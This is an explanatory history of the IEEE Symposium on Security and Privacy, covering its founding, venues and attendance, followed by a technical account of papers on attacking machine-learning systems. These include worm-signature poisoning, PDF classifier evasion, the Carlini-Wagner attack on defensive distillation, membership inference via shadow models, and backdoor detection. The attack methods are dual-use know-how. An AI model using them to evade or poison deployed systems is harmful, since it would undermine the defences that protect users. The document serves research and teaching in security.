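# The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy and its turn to attacks on machine learning

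## What is the symposium, and why is it called Oakland?

The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy is an academic conference on computer security and electronic privacy. It has met every year since 1980, longer than any other research meeting on computer security. Its sponsor is the Technical Community on Security and Privacy (TCSP, formerly a "technical committee"), a volunteer body in the Computer Society of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE). The symposium's name is abbreviated in print as IEEE S&P or SSP, but researchers call it "Oakland" in conversation because it met for its first three decades at the Claremont Resort. The hotel's front door is in Oakland and its back door is in Berkeley, as Neumann, Peisert and Schaefer (2014) note in a retrospective.

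The programme ranges from cryptography and operating systems to online abuse. The call for papers for the most recent meeting, IEEE TCSP's *IEEE Security and Privacy Symposium 2026*, lists 33 topics of interest. Four concern machine learning, in which software learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. All four treat the learning system as something to attack or protect.

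In computer security, a conference paper is itself the publication, whereas in many sciences a conference talk announces work that a journal will publish later. The symposium takes only unpublished work, forbids authors to submit the same paper to a journal or another conference at the same time, and publishes accepted papers straight away. The programme committee, a group of researchers led by one or more programme chairs, reviews submissions without seeing the authors' names and chooses which to accept.

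A paper at the symposium therefore counts much like an article in a leading journal does in other fields. Neumann, Peisert and Schaefer rank the symposium among the "big four" security conferences and report that it has unusual influence on university tenure committees. They do not settle on a reason, but suggest its breadth, its age and its link to a large professional society. Its low acceptance rate probably helped too. In the years before 2014 the symposium accepted well under 15 percent of submissions, sometimes under 10, while the rates at its rivals rose to between 15 and 20 percent. The three concede that at such rates luck may decide whether some excellent papers are accepted, so a rejection does not mean that a paper is bad.

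### The founding of 1980

The first meeting ran from 14 to 16 April 1980. Accounts of it disagree on some basic points, including who founded it. *Reflections on the 30th Anniversary of the IEEE Symposium*, a 2010 history by Neumann, Bishop and colleagues, credits Stan Ames and George Davida, who organised the meeting "more or less by the seat of their pants". Davida named a different partner in October 2007, when Cynthia Irvine, the incoming chair of the technical committee, wrote to ask him how the committee had begun: "Rein Turn and I were the founders for this" (Davida and Irvine, 2007, *History, IEEE Security and Privacy Technical Committee*).

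The two versions conflict less than they seem to, because Irvine had asked who founded the committee, not the meeting. But Davida added that he and Turn quickly organised the conference after the society's governing board approved the committee, around 1979. He did not mention Ames, and he warned that his memory was getting hazy. Other records show that all three were involved. Turn wrote the opening paper in the 1980 volume and chaired the committee in 1981, when Ames was general chair, the person who runs the event. Most likely, Davida and Turn set up the committee and Ames joined them in starting the meeting.

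The 2014 retrospective puts attendance at 50, while the 2010 history names 46 people, a difference that rounding could explain. The attendees included Whitfield Diffie, Martin Hellman, Ralph Merkle and Adi Shamir, who had all helped to create public-key cryptography in the preceding few years, as well as people who designed secure operating systems for the US government.

The 1980 meeting did produce a volume of proceedings. dblp's *1st S&P 1980*, an entry in a bibliographic database of computer science, lists it with an ISBN and 19 papers with page numbers. Irvine's letter also cites the 1980 proceedings as evidence that the committee sponsored the meeting. IEEE TCSP's *History of the Security and Privacy Symposium* states that there were no proceedings that year, which may reflect a delay in printing. According to Neumann and colleagues, the IEEE Computer Society only began to deliver proceedings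 in time for the meeting in 1984.

### Cryptographers and systems researchers

Judging by their titles, seven of the 19 papers in that first volume are about cryptography, and most of the rest deal with databases, operating systems and controlling access to data. Open academic research on cryptography was still young, and the US government was uneasy about it. Davida recalled in the same correspondence that the National Security Agency had moved to impose secrecy orders on him and one other person. A committee of the American Council on Education then recommended, with only Davida voting against, that researchers voluntarily submit cryptography papers for review before publication.

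The two groups hardly mixed at the symposium. In both 1980 and 1981, cryptographers walked out of a systems session to hold private discussions. The second time, every member of a cryptography panel left and missed the next panel, on operating systems and formal methods (using mathematical proof to show that a program meets its specification). Neumann, the 1982 programme chair, responded by putting operating systems, cryptography and formal methods into a single panel.

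Cryptographers were the first community with its own problems and its own idea of a good result that the symposium had to absorb, and it only partly succeeded. The 2014 retrospective suggests that the early meetings may have inspired the International Association for Cryptologic Research and its Crypto conference in Santa Barbara, where the deep theory has stayed. Cryptography later returned to Oakland, largely through its applications. SoS-VO's *47th IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy*, a listing on an online hub for security researchers, records that the 2026 symposium met "in cooperation with" the association.

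### Venues, attendance and format

The symposium left the Claremont in 2012, when attendance exceeded the hotel's fire limits. It moved first to San Francisco, where it soon outgrew the St. Francis hotel too, and then moved to San Jose in 2014. By 2018 it was back in San Francisco, at the Hyatt Regency. The pandemic moved the 2020 and 2021 meetings online.

The symposium stayed in the San Francisco Bay Area through all these moves, but it will leave in 2027. IEEE TCSP (2024) asked its members where to hold that year's meeting, and the steering committee later voted for Montreal. According to the symposium's 2027 site, it will run from 17 to 19 May at Le Centre Sheraton, with workshops on 20 May. The nickname is still in use more than a decade after the symposium left its original hotel. Neumann, Peisert and Schaefer remark that both words of "Oakland Conference" are wrong, and that the founders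 were lucky to choose "symposium" because in 2013 the US Navy barred its personnel from any meeting with "conference" in its name.

Attendance grew unevenly. Most of these figures come from the committee's own history page, which marks many of the early ones as estimates.

| Year | Attendance | Remark |
|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 46 to 50 | accounts differ |
| 1982 | 100 | |
| 1988 | 345 | |
| 1994 | 200 | |
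| 2010 | 345 | last meeting but one at the Claremont |
| 2015 | 571 | San Jose |
| 2019 | 739 | includes workshops; 683 at the symposium itself |
| 2020 | 1,963 | online |
| 2025 | 669 | includes workshops |

The symposium was no bigger in 2010 than in 1988. Most of the growth came in the following decade, though the page overstates the increase from 2018 to 2019 by mixing two kinds of count. Its 2018 figure of 591 nearly matches the 592 that Li (2018), in *Report from General Chair*, gives for the symposium alone. Its 2019 figure of 739 is the total reported by Gondree (2019), the next general chair, which includes workshop-only visitors. Counted the same way in both years, symposium attendance rose by about 15 percent, compared with 25 percent by the page's figures.

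Registrations then fell by 10.3 percent in 2025, while submissions rose by a further 18.9 percent, according to IEEE TCSP's *2025 TCSP Business Meeting* (2025). Travel difficulties may be part of the reason for the drop in attendance. The symposium no longer allows remote talks, and substitutes presented 17 papers that year, 12 of them because of visa problems or worries about visas.

The growing number of papers also ended one of the symposium's oldest customs, the single track, in which all talks were given one after another in the same room. In 2018 the programme reached 63 papers, which Li described as the limit for a single track. Members voted on alternatives that year and leaned towards parallel sessions, but they had no figures on the cost, and the committee planned a final vote for 2019. The programme committee then accepted 84 papers, too many for the organisers to wait for that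 vote. IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy's *S&P 2019 Announcement* (2019) reported growth of about a third, equivalent to an extra day of talks, and introduced two parallel sessions. IEEE TCSP's *2019 TCSP Business Meeting* (2019) put the cost of the change at roughly $30,000.

Neumann, Peisert and Schaefer had expected the single track to keep acceptance rates low for as long as it lasted. The rate did not rise immediately after the single track ended. It stayed at about 12 percent in 2019 because submissions had also grown.

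By 2026 full-length talks took too much room, even in parallel sessions. Citing venue limits and costs, the organisers cut each talk to between five and seven minutes and required every author team to present a poster straight afterwards. The *Editor's Letter* (2026) in *Cipher*, the committee's newsletter, called the result a "lightning-round event". In 2025, food and drink alone came to about $350,000 of an estimated $746,000 in costs.

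The reviewing rules for 2026 reflect the same pressure. There are two submission cycles a year, and no one may be an author on more than six papers in either. Anyone who exceeds the cap loses all their submissions for that cycle. Reviewers reject some papers early, and authors can answer questions about the rest before the committee decides. The committee can then only accept or reject a paper, and a rejected paper cannot be resubmitted until a year after its original submission. The symposium prints a short "meta-review" with each accepted paper, giving the committee's reasons for accepting it and any remaining concerns. The symposium has kept the short talks, the posters and the cap for 2027. Its new call also requires authors to disclose and justify any use of generative AI, and bars them from listing an AI as an author.

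### Terms for attacks on learning systems

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories. For example, a spam filter marks each message as spam or legitimate. To train the filter, the developer supplies thousands of messages that people have already labelled, and an algorithm adjusts the numbers inside the model, called parameters, until the model's answers match the labels as well as possible. In symbols, the model is a function *f* with parameters *θ*. Training chooses *θ* to make the average error on the training examples small, and the trained model returns *f*(*x*) for each new input *x*.

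A threat model is a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can do. For the spam filter, it might be that the spammer wants to get a single advertisement through, can send any number of test messages, and learns only whether each one arrives. Security claims depend heavily on the threat model, since a filter that stops this spammer may quickly fail against another who has a copy of *θ*.

In an evasion attack, the attacker changes the input, without altering the trained model, so that the model misclassifies it. For example, a spammer writes "fr3e m0ney" and the filter lets the message through. Researchers call the altered input an adversarial example. With images, the change can be too small for a person to notice. Given a model *f* and an image *x*, the attacker looks for a small change *δ* such that *f*(*x* + *δ*) differs from *f*(*x*).

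A poisoning attack comes earlier and corrupts the training data, so that training produces a faulty *θ*. In the spam example, the spammer opens hundreds of mail accounts and marks advertisements as legitimate in each one, and the next version of the filter learns to accept such advertisements.

A backdoor is a planted behaviour that a model shows only when a chosen trigger appears in the input. A filter with a backdoor might pass every ordinary test but let through any message containing a certain nonsense word. Poisoning is a common way to plant a backdoor, but a dishonest supplier of pretrained models could plant one directly.

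Membership inference is an attack on privacy that does not require the model to make a mistake. The attacker uses the model's outputs to work out whether a given record was in the training data. Suppose a cancer clinic trains a model on its patients' records. An outsider who already has one person's record feeds it to the model, gets an unusually confident answer, and concludes that the person was a patient there. This works because models often fit their training examples more closely than new ones.

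Adversarial machine learning is the study of all these attacks and the defences against them. Here, an ML-security paper means one that attacks, defends or audits a learning system. This excludes a paper that trains a better spam filter, because it uses learning only as a tool against spam.

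## How did machine learning appear at the symposium before 2016?

Machine learning first appeared at the symposium as a way to detect intruders. Passwords and access controls keep out people who lack permission, but they do little against a thief with somebody else's password or an employee who misuses their own access. A program that learns how a system normally behaves can detect the unusual activity, even if nobody has seen that kind of attack before. From the mid-2000s, a handful of papers instead studied how attackers could fool the learning program itself or extract secrets from it.

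### Profiles of normal behaviour

In 1986 Dorothy Denning, then at the research institute SRI International, set out the basic design in *An Intrusion-Detection Model*. She had attended the symposium's first meeting in 1980. Her model rests on the hypothesis that breaking into a system involves using it abnormally. It builds statistical profiles from the system's audit records, which log each login, command and file access. A profile might describe how much output a user named Smith receives in a session.

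One version keeps the mean *m* and the standard deviation *s* (a measure of spread) of all past values, and flags any new value outside the range *m* ± *ds*, where the operator chooses *d*. By Chebyshev's inequality, at most 1/*d*² of values fall outside that range, whatever their distribution. With *d* = 4, the limit is 6.25 percent. In real data the share is usually much smaller, but the guarantee alone allows too many false alarms for someone who has to check thousands of sessions a day.

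Each new record also updates the profile, so the system learns what is normal for each user. Denning saw that a person might escape detection by changing their behaviour gradually, or by behaving oddly from the first day to cover later misuse. These are now called poisoning attacks. Denning suggested comparing new users with everyone else, and noted that a model that follows trends over time could detect slow shifts, though it needs more computation. The paper reports no experiments, and the first open question it lists is whether the approach detects intrusions at all.

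Ten years later, Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues applied the idea to programs instead of people in *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes* (1996). They took their inspiration from the immune system, which distinguishes the body's own cells from foreign ones. Their detector watches system calls, the requests a running program makes to the operating system, such as to open or read a file. A large program may never run exactly the same way twice, but they found that the order of its calls over short stretches hardly varies.

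The detector first records which calls follow which during normal runs. Suppose it looks three steps ahead, and a normal run produces these eight calls:

open, read, mmap, mmap, open, getrlimit, mmap, close

(The call "mmap" maps a file into memory, and "getrlimit" asks for a resource limit.) Now suppose that a later run has "open" in fourth place instead of "mmap":

open, read, mmap, **open**, open, getrlimit, mmap, close

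The detector finds four pairs that it has never seen at that distance.

| Call | Unfamiliar follower | Steps later | Followers seen at that distance in the normal run |
|---|---|---|---|
| open (first) | open | 3 | mmap, close |
| read | open | 2 | mmap |
| open (fourth) | open | 1 | read, getrlimit |
| open (fourth) | getrlimit | 2 | mmap |

A trace of this length contains 18 pairs to check, so the mismatch rate is 4/18, or 22 percent.

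Forrest and colleagues tested this mainly on sendmail, a mail program with a long record of security holes. They sent it 112 artificial messages, which produced over 1.5 million system calls but only about 1,500 distinct patterns. They then ran known attacks on sendmail and on a printing program. When they compared 11 calls at a time, between 0.3 and 5.3 percent of the patterns in the successful attacks were unfamiliar. The weakest signal came from "decode", an attack that uses an old mail alias to overwrite files.

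The detector would probably miss an intruder who logged in with a stolen account, or one who grabbed a file in the moment before a program restricted access to it, because the monitored program would make its usual calls. The experiments also did not show how many false alarms a busy mail server would cause, since the messages were artificial. A follow-up published elsewhere, *Learning Patterns from Unix Process Execution Traces for Intrusion Detection* (1997), applied machine-learning algorithms to normal and abnormal runs of sendmail and identified all the abnormal runs in a set of test traces.

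### Why six?

The same group later built a simpler detector called stide, which stores sequences of calls of a fixed length and reports any sequence it hasn't stored. It seemed to need sequences of at least six calls to catch every attack in the group's data, and nobody knew why. At the symposium in 2001, Wenke Lee and Dong Xiang suggested that conditional entropy, a measure of how hard the next call is to predict from those before it, might explain this. In the sendmail data, conditional entropy fell to very small values at a sequence length of six or seven.

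In 2002, Tan and Maxion found a more mundane answer in *Why 6?*. They repeated the original experiments and got the same result. Then they generated a stream of a million symbols and inserted sequences that were new as a whole but made up entirely of familiar shorter pieces. Stide detected such a sequence only when its window was at least as long as the sequence, because a shorter window contained only familiar pieces.

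In the real data, Tan and Maxion tabulated 11 attack traces, and 10 of them contained an unfamiliar sequence of just two calls. The shortest unfamiliar sequence in the other, one of the decode traces, was six calls long: fork, connect, close, close, connect, open. Without that trace, the magic number would have been smaller. Tan and Maxion also showed that entropy drops at length six even in completely random data, where there is nothing to learn.

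Neumann and colleagues praise the study for bringing the scientific method to the field and for showing how well the original researchers had documented their work. The study also showed that a good detection rate can reveal little about a detector. Tan and Maxion warned that nobody had traced the six calls to the attack, so the calls might have been harmless behaviour missing from the training data. They also asked whether an attacker could rewrite an attack to use only familiar sequences, or unfamiliar ones longer than the detector's window. Their preliminary results indicated that this kind of evasion attack was possible.

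### The case against learning for intrusion detection

By 2010 researchers had published many learning-based intrusion detectors, but few organisations ran one on a real network. Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson asked why in *Outside the Closed World*, presented at that year's symposium. They argued that intrusion detection differs in several ways from product recommendation and spam filtering, where learning worked well.

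Learning algorithms are better at recognising things similar to what they have already seen than at spotting something new, which is what an anomaly detector has to do. Its errors also waste more time than those of a book recommender, because an analyst may spend hours on a false alarm, whereas a shopper ignores a bad recommendation. Suppose a network carries a million connections a day, of which ten are attacks. A detector that catches all ten and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest raises about 10,000 false alarms, so only about one alarm in a thousand is real.

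Even a correct alarm may be of little use, because it shows the operator that some traffic is unusual but not whether it is dangerous. Sommer and Paxson called this the semantic gap. Ordinary network traffic also varies so much that unusual events are constant. Finally, they argued that researchers could hardly measure progress, because privacy concerns kept real traffic out of public data sets and the standard public sets were about a decade old.

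Almost all of this would hold even if no attacker ever tried to fool the detector. Sommer and Paxson discussed evasion as one of several difficulties in evaluating detectors, but they thought the risk was small in many environments. They reasoned that evading a learning system took skill and time, and that most attackers of the day went after any vulnerable machine they could find.

The earlier papers support the points about errors and data. Denning had already asked whether anomalies caused by intrusions could be told apart from others, and the doubt about the six calls in the decode trace is a small example of the semantic gap. The argument about attackers is weaker because it depends on an attacker having to put in fresh effort for each victim, and a paper at the symposium four years earlier had described an attack in which a worm did that work automatically.

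### The learner as a target

A worm is a program that copies itself from one machine to another. Firewalls can block a known worm by looking for its signature, a pattern of bytes that appears in every copy. Polymorphic worms make this harder by changing most of their bytes each time they spread, although a few bytes usually have to stay the same for the attack to work. At the 2005 symposium, James Newsome, Brad Karp and Dawn Song presented Polygraph, which finds those fixed bytes automatically by comparing a pool of suspicious network flows (the data sent over a connection) with a pool of innocent ones. Some innocent flows always end up in the suspicious pool by mistake, but the researchers reported that Polygraph still worked even when 80 percent of that pool was innocent.

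Perdisci, Dagon and colleagues (2006), in *Misleading Worm Signature Generators Using Deliberate Noise Injection*, showed that far less noise is enough to mislead a signature generator if the noise is deliberate. With each attack on a machine, their simulated worm also sent a decoy flow to the same address. The decoy looked suspicious for the same reasons as the worm, so both entered the pool of suspicious traffic. One decoy per worm copy meant 50 percent noise.

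Two of Polygraph's three types of signature consist of strings shared by every flow in a group of similar flows. Each decoy shared some random bytes with its own copy of the worm but left out the fixed bytes that the attack needed. So Polygraph tended to group each copy with its decoy, and produced a signature that matched no other copy.

The third type, the Bayes signature, gives each string *t* a score:

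*λ*(*t*) = log [ *p*(*t* | suspicious) / *p*(*t* | innocent) ]

A string's score is high when it is much more common in suspicious flows than in innocent ones. Polygraph adds up the scores of all the strings it finds in a flow and flags the flow if the total passes a threshold. To defeat this, the worm put fragments of ordinary web traffic in its decoys. For example, the text "Firefox/0.10.1", which identifies a browser, appeared in 12.2 percent of normal requests. The worm cut it into overlapping nine-character pieces and scattered them through the decoys, so that each piece got a modest score. A genuine request from that browser contained every piece, so its total could exceed the worm's.

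No threshold could then work well. In a test with this string and one other, a threshold of 9.5 caught every copy of the worm but also flagged 11.74 percent of innocent flows, and any higher threshold missed every copy.

Perdisci and colleagues concluded that 50 percent noise could stop Polygraph from producing useful signatures most of the time. Their figures support this for most of the signature types individually, but not for all three together. With one decoy per copy, the attack defeated all three in 44.4 percent of runs using one pair of strings and in 20 percent using another. Two decoys per copy raised these rates to 62.2 and 85 percent. Polygraph's code was not public, so the team tested a version it had rebuilt from the published description.

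One response was to clean the training data. In *Casting out Demons*, presented in 2008, Gabriela Cretu and co-authors split the data into short periods, trained a small model on each, and used the models' votes to remove items that looked abnormal. This relies on an attack appearing in only a few of the periods, so a long, steady attack could still get through. Neumann and colleagues count the paper among several that year that moved the symposium's attention from securing computers to securing data. They also date the symposium's first paper on the security of recommender systems to 2009.

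In their 2011 paper *"You Might Also Like"*, Joseph Calandrino and co-authors studied what recommender systems reveal about their users. The attacker knows a few things that a person has bought or rated, and watches the public lists of related items for those products. If the same new item climbs several of the lists at around the same time, the person has probably just bought it. The team demonstrated such inferences on data from services including Amazon and Last.fm. Like membership inference, the attack recovers private facts from a system's normal outputs.

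In 2014, Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov presented *Practical Evasion of a Learning-Based Classifier*, which targeted PDFrate, a working online service that scored uploaded PDF files for signs of malicious code. PDFrate used 202 features of a file, such as counts of certain keywords, and the researchers could reproduce 135 of them from public descriptions. They compared attackers who knew only the features with others who also knew the training data, the type of classifier, or both. An attacker without the real training data could collect similar files and train a substitute model to practise on.

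Their attack added content to a part of the file that PDF readers skip but PDFrate read. The malicious code still ran, but the file's features now resembled those of a harmless document. PDFrate's scores fell substantially even under simple attacks. A defence that PDFrate's designers had proposed helped only against the exact attack they had anticipated. The results showed that evading a deployed detector did not require full knowledge of it, which answered part of Sommer and Paxson's argument, though the attackers were still researchers and not criminals.

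In 2015, Yinzhi Cao and Junfeng Yang sought a faster way than retraining from scratch to remove the effect of poisoned data or a user's withdrawn record from a model. *Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning* proposed building models from a small number of sums over the training data. To forget a record, the owner subtracts its contribution from each sum and recomputes the model. The method is exact and fast for simple algorithms that can be built this way, but it does not carry over easily to deep neural networks, whose training cannot be reduced to a few fixed sums.

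Most of the early work on attacking learning systems appeared elsewhere. Marco Barreno and co-authors published *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* at an Asian security conference in 2006, and classified attacks partly by whether they tamper with training or only probe the finished model. From 2008 researchers could regularly present such work at AISec, a workshop held alongside the ACM Conference on Computer and Communications Security, one of the symposium's main rivals. In 2013 Battista Biggio and co-authors showed at a European machine-learning conference how to use a model's gradient, which gives the direction in which its output changes fastest, to craft evasion attacks on classifiers of handwritten digits and PDF files. In the same year Christian Szegedy and co-authors released *Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks*, which reported that changes too small for a person to see could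 make an image classifier fail, and that other networks often misclassified the same altered images.

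## Which papers of 2016 to 2019 made attacks on machine learning a regular subject?

Before 2016, the symposium published a paper on attacking machine learning systems only every few years. Three papers from 2016 and 2017 did much to make such attacks a regular subject. One proposed a defence against adversarial examples, another broke that defence a year later, and the third showed how an outsider could find out whose records had been used to train a model.

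### Defensive distillation

A neural network that sorts images first computes one number for each class, called a logit. A function called softmax then turns the logits *z*₁, …, *z*ₙ into probabilities:

*F*ᵢ(*x*) = *e*^(*z*ᵢ/*T*) / [ *e*^(*z*₁/*T*) + … + *e*^(*z*ₙ/*T*) ]

*T* is the temperature, which is normally 1. Raising it makes the probabilities more even, and at very high temperatures each class's probability gets close to 1/*n*.

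Geoffrey Hinton and co-authors had used high temperatures in distillation, a way of training a small network to copy the probabilities of a large one. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, turned this into a defence, which they presented at the 2016 symposium. Their two networks have the same design, and the procedure has four steps:

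1. Train the first network on labelled images at a high temperature, such as 20 or 100.
2. Run it on the same images and record its probabilities. A badly written 7 might get 0.6 for "7" and 0.4 for "1".
3. Train the second network at the same temperature, with these probabilities as the labels.
4. Set the temperature back to 1 and put the second network to use.

Ordinary labels push a network towards complete confidence, even about an ambiguous image. The team expected softer labels to make the second network's answers change less abruptly between similar images. This would shrink its gradients, which attackers use to decide which pixels to change.

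They tested the defence on two standard collections: MNIST, which contains handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, which contains small colour photographs of ten kinds of thing, such as cats and trucks. For each of 100 images, an attack from the group's own earlier work tried to produce each of the nine wrong answers by changing at most 112 input values. It succeeded in this percentage of attempts:

| Training | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
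|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 95.89 | 87.89 |
| *T* = 1 | 91 | 92.78 |
| *T* = 5 | 24.67 | 67 |
| *T* = 20 | 1.34 | 18.23 |
| *T* = 100 | 0.45 | 5.11 |

The defence lowered accuracy on unaltered images by less than 1.4 percentage points. It also made the gradients much smaller. Without distillation, the average gradient was below 10⁻⁴⁰ for 8 of 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, but at *T* = 100 it was that small for 7,908 of them.

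The explanation for this was incomplete. Papernot and colleagues proved that a higher temperature reduces the gradients if the logits stay the same, but the finished network runs at temperature 1. They suggested that training had built the lower sensitivity into the network's parameters, and acknowledged that this needed further formal analysis.

### The Carlini and Wagner attack

At the 2017 symposium, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner showed that distillation had only made adversarial examples harder for existing attacks to find. The attack that Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, describe assumes an attacker with a full copy of the network. Given an image *x* and a target class *t*, the attacker looks for the change *δ* that solves this problem:

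minimise ‖*δ*‖ + *c* · *f*(*x* + *δ*), keeping every pixel value between 0 and 1

The first term is the size of the change. Carlini and Wagner built a version of the attack for each of three measures of size: the number of pixels changed, the ordinary (Euclidean) distance between the two images, and the largest change to any one pixel. The second term is a penalty on the logits:

*f*(*x*′) = max( largest logit of any other class − logit of *t*, 0 )

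The penalty is positive while any other class scores higher than *t*, and zero otherwise. The constant *c* balances the two terms. If *c* is too small, the search barely changes the image, and if it is too large, the search changes the image more than necessary. The attack therefore tries different values to find the smallest *c* that works.

The pair compared seven penalties. The worst led to changes about three times as large as the best did, and it was the one that earlier work had most often recommended.

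Working with logits also avoids the vanishing gradients. During training at *T* = 100, softmax divides every logit by 100, so the network learns to produce logits about 100 times larger. Carlini and Wagner found that the average combined size of an image's logits rose from 5.8 to 482 in their own networks. When the temperature returns to 1, softmax no longer scales the logits down, and one class gets a probability so close to 1 that the computer rounds the other probabilities, and the gradients, to zero.

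Suppose, for example, that an image has a single pixel *x*, which starts at 0, and there are two classes. Class 1 is correct and class 2 is the attacker's target. In the ordinary network, the logit of class 1 leads that of class 2 by 5 − 10*x*. In the distilled network, the lead is 100 times larger, 500 − 1000*x*. At temperature 1, the probability of class 2 is 1/(1 + *e*^lead).

| | Ordinary network | Distilled network |
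|---|---|---|
| Lead of class 1 at *x* = 0 | 5 | 500 |
| Probability of class 2 at *x* = 0 | 0.0067 | about 10⁻²¹⁷, stored as 0 |
| Slope of that probability | 0.066 | 0 |
| Slope of the lead | −10 | −1000 |
| Value of *x* where the answer changes | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The usual 32-bit format cannot hold a positive number smaller than about 10⁻⁴⁵. An attacker who tries to raise the probability of class 2 in the distilled network therefore sees a slope of zero and cannot tell which way to move the pixel. If the attacker instead tries to reduce the lead, the slope is steep and the attacker soon reaches 0.5. The distilled network is no harder to fool, because both networks change their answer at the same point.

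The new attacks found an adversarial example for every image tested on the distilled networks, under all three measures. Like Tan and Maxion in their study of six-call sequences, Carlini and Wagner repeated the original experiment and reproduced its result. The old attack failed more often as the temperature rose, but with their own attack, temperature had almost no effect on how much an MNIST image had to change (correlation −0.05).

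In "Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks", Carlini and Wagner concluded that distillation added almost no security. It helped a little more on CIFAR-10, where the average Euclidean change needed to make the network misclassify an image as a randomly chosen target class rose from 0.33 to 0.60. They could not explain why an older, faster attack still failed on distilled networks after they had corrected for the large logits.

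A second test needed no gradients from the defended network. The pair made adversarial examples that an ordinary network scored much higher for the target class than for any other, then gave the same images to a distilled network. When the margin between the scores was large enough, every example fooled the distilled network too.

Carlini and Wagner asked anyone proposing a defence to try both tests on it first. Their attack became a common benchmark, as *Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last Hidden Layer Activations for Adversarial Robustness* (2022) notes. A survey, *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), suggests that distillation can be seen as "gradient masking", in which a defence hides the gradient from attackers but leaves the adversarial examples in place.

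### Membership inference

The third paper, also from the 2017 symposium, concerned privacy. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, carried out membership inference using only queries to a model, without knowing how it works inside. For each query the model returns a probability for every class. The attack goes as follows:

1. The attacker collects or invents records similar to the training data.
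2. They use these records to train several "shadow models" that imitate the target, if possible on the same commercial service. They know exactly which records went into each one.
3. They query each shadow model with its own training records and with an equal number of other records, and label the answers "in" or "out".
4. They train an attack model to tell the two kinds of answer apart.
5. They send the record in question to the target and pass its answer to the attack model.

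An attacker with no similar data can use the target model to generate some. They start with a random record, change a few features at a time, and keep the changes that raise the model's confidence. This took an average of 156 queries per record in the team's tests.

The main test used shopping histories. Each record showed which of 600 products a customer had bought, and the models sorted customers into 100 shopping styles. The team trained models on 10,000 records through Amazon's machine-learning service and Google's Prediction API, which Google has since closed.

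They measured precision, the share of records the attack labelled as members that really were members. Guessing would give 50 percent. The median across the 100 classes was 94 percent for Google's model and 74 percent for Amazon's with default settings, and the attack found almost all the members. (The paper's introduction calls these figures accuracies.) With invented records, overall precision against Google's model was still 90 percent, but the attack found only about half the members. A Google model trained on hospital stays in Texas leaked less, with precision above 70 percent for half of the medical procedures it predicted.

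These tests used equal numbers of members and non-members. Against Google's shopping model, the attack had an overall precision of 93.5 percent and found 99.4 percent of members, so it wrongly flagged about 7 percent of non-members. If only one candidate in a hundred were a member, precision would fall to about 13 percent.

Much of the leak came from overfitting, a model's closer fit to its training examples. These are results for models trained by Google's service, in percent:

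| Task | Accuracy on training data | Accuracy on new data | Attack precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income from census data | 84.8 | 84.2 | 50.3 |
| Shopping, 2 styles | 99.9 | 98.4 | 50.5 |
| Shopping, 10 styles | 99.9 | 86.6 | 55.0 |
| Shopping, 20 styles | 100 | 78.1 | 59.0 |
| Shopping, 50 styles | 100 | 69.3 | 86.0 |
| Shopping, 100 styles | 99.9 | 65.9 | 93.5 |

The attack did no better than guessing when a model was nearly as accurate on new data as on its training data. But the shopping results don't isolate the effect of overfitting, because models with more classes also give the attacker more probabilities to examine. The type of model matters too. With non-default settings, Amazon's model was more overfitted than Google's, with 100 percent accuracy on training data and 50.4 percent on new data, yet the attack's median precision against it was lower, at 84 percent.

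Reducing overfitting improved both privacy and accuracy, up to a point. The team trained its own shopping model with regularisation, a standard remedy for overfitting that penalises large parameters. A moderate penalty raised the model's accuracy on new data from 66 to 72 percent and cut the attack's accuracy from 92 to 77 percent. A stronger penalty lowered the attack's accuracy to 53 percent, but also lowered the model's to 63 percent. When the model returned only the most likely class, without probabilities, the attack was still right 66 percent of the time.

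Later papers showed that the attack could be much simpler. *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (2017) nearly matched the original accuracy with a basic threshold test, and *ML-Leaks* (2018) used one shadow model instead of many. Attackers therefore needed less skill and computing power than Shokri and colleagues had assumed, which made the risk more serious.

### How the subject widened in 2018 and 2019

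The next two meetings covered most of the other attacks on learning systems. *Manipulating Machine Learning* (Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues, 2018) extended poisoning to linear regression, which predicts a number instead of a category. In a case study on doses of the blood thinner warfarin, the attack changed the doses of three-quarters of patients by an average of 93 percent. The paper's defence, which repeatedly fits the model and leaves out the points that fit worst, kept the model's error within 1 percent of its level without poisoning.

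Other researchers looked for defences with a proof. At the same meeting, Timon Gehr and co-authors presented AI2, which follows a set of altered images through a network at once. If every possible output gives the right class, the set contains no adversarial example.

In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*, Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018) cited the failure of distillation as one reason to want guaranteed robustness. Their system, PixelDP, adds random noise inside the network and averages its answers over many runs. Differential privacy is a mathematical framework for limiting how much one record can affect a result. PixelDP uses it to limit how much a small change to the image can affect the average. If the top class is far enough ahead, no change up to a certain size can alter the answer, but the guarantee does not cover larger changes. PixelDP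 was the first defence of this kind to work on a network as large as Google's Inception.

In 2019, Bolun Wang and co-authors presented *Neural Cleanse*, a method for detecting backdoors in neural networks. For each class, the method searches for the smallest pattern that makes a network assign any image to that class. If one class needs a much smaller pattern than the rest, it is probably the target of a backdoor.

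Two other papers that year examined collaborative learning, in which several parties train a shared model by exchanging updates to its parameters without sharing their data. Melis, Song and colleagues (2018) found in *Exploiting Unintended Feature Leakage in Collaborative Learning* that the updates reveal facts unrelated to the model's task. For example, while the parties trained a model to recognise gender, one of them could work out when a particular person first appeared in another party's photos. On image tasks, the attack weakened with more than about a dozen participants.

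In *Comprehensive Privacy Analysis of Deep Learning*, Nasr, Shokri and Houmansadr (2018) gave the membership attacker access to the model's parameters. They tested a public image classifier that was 82 percent accurate on new images. An attacker who saw only its outputs was right 54.5 percent of the time, while one who also used its gradients was right 74.3 percent of the time. In collaborative training, a dishonest central server that isolated one participant was right 87.3 percent of the time. They described the classifier as well generalised, though a model with 82 percent accuracy on new images may still fit its training images considerably better.

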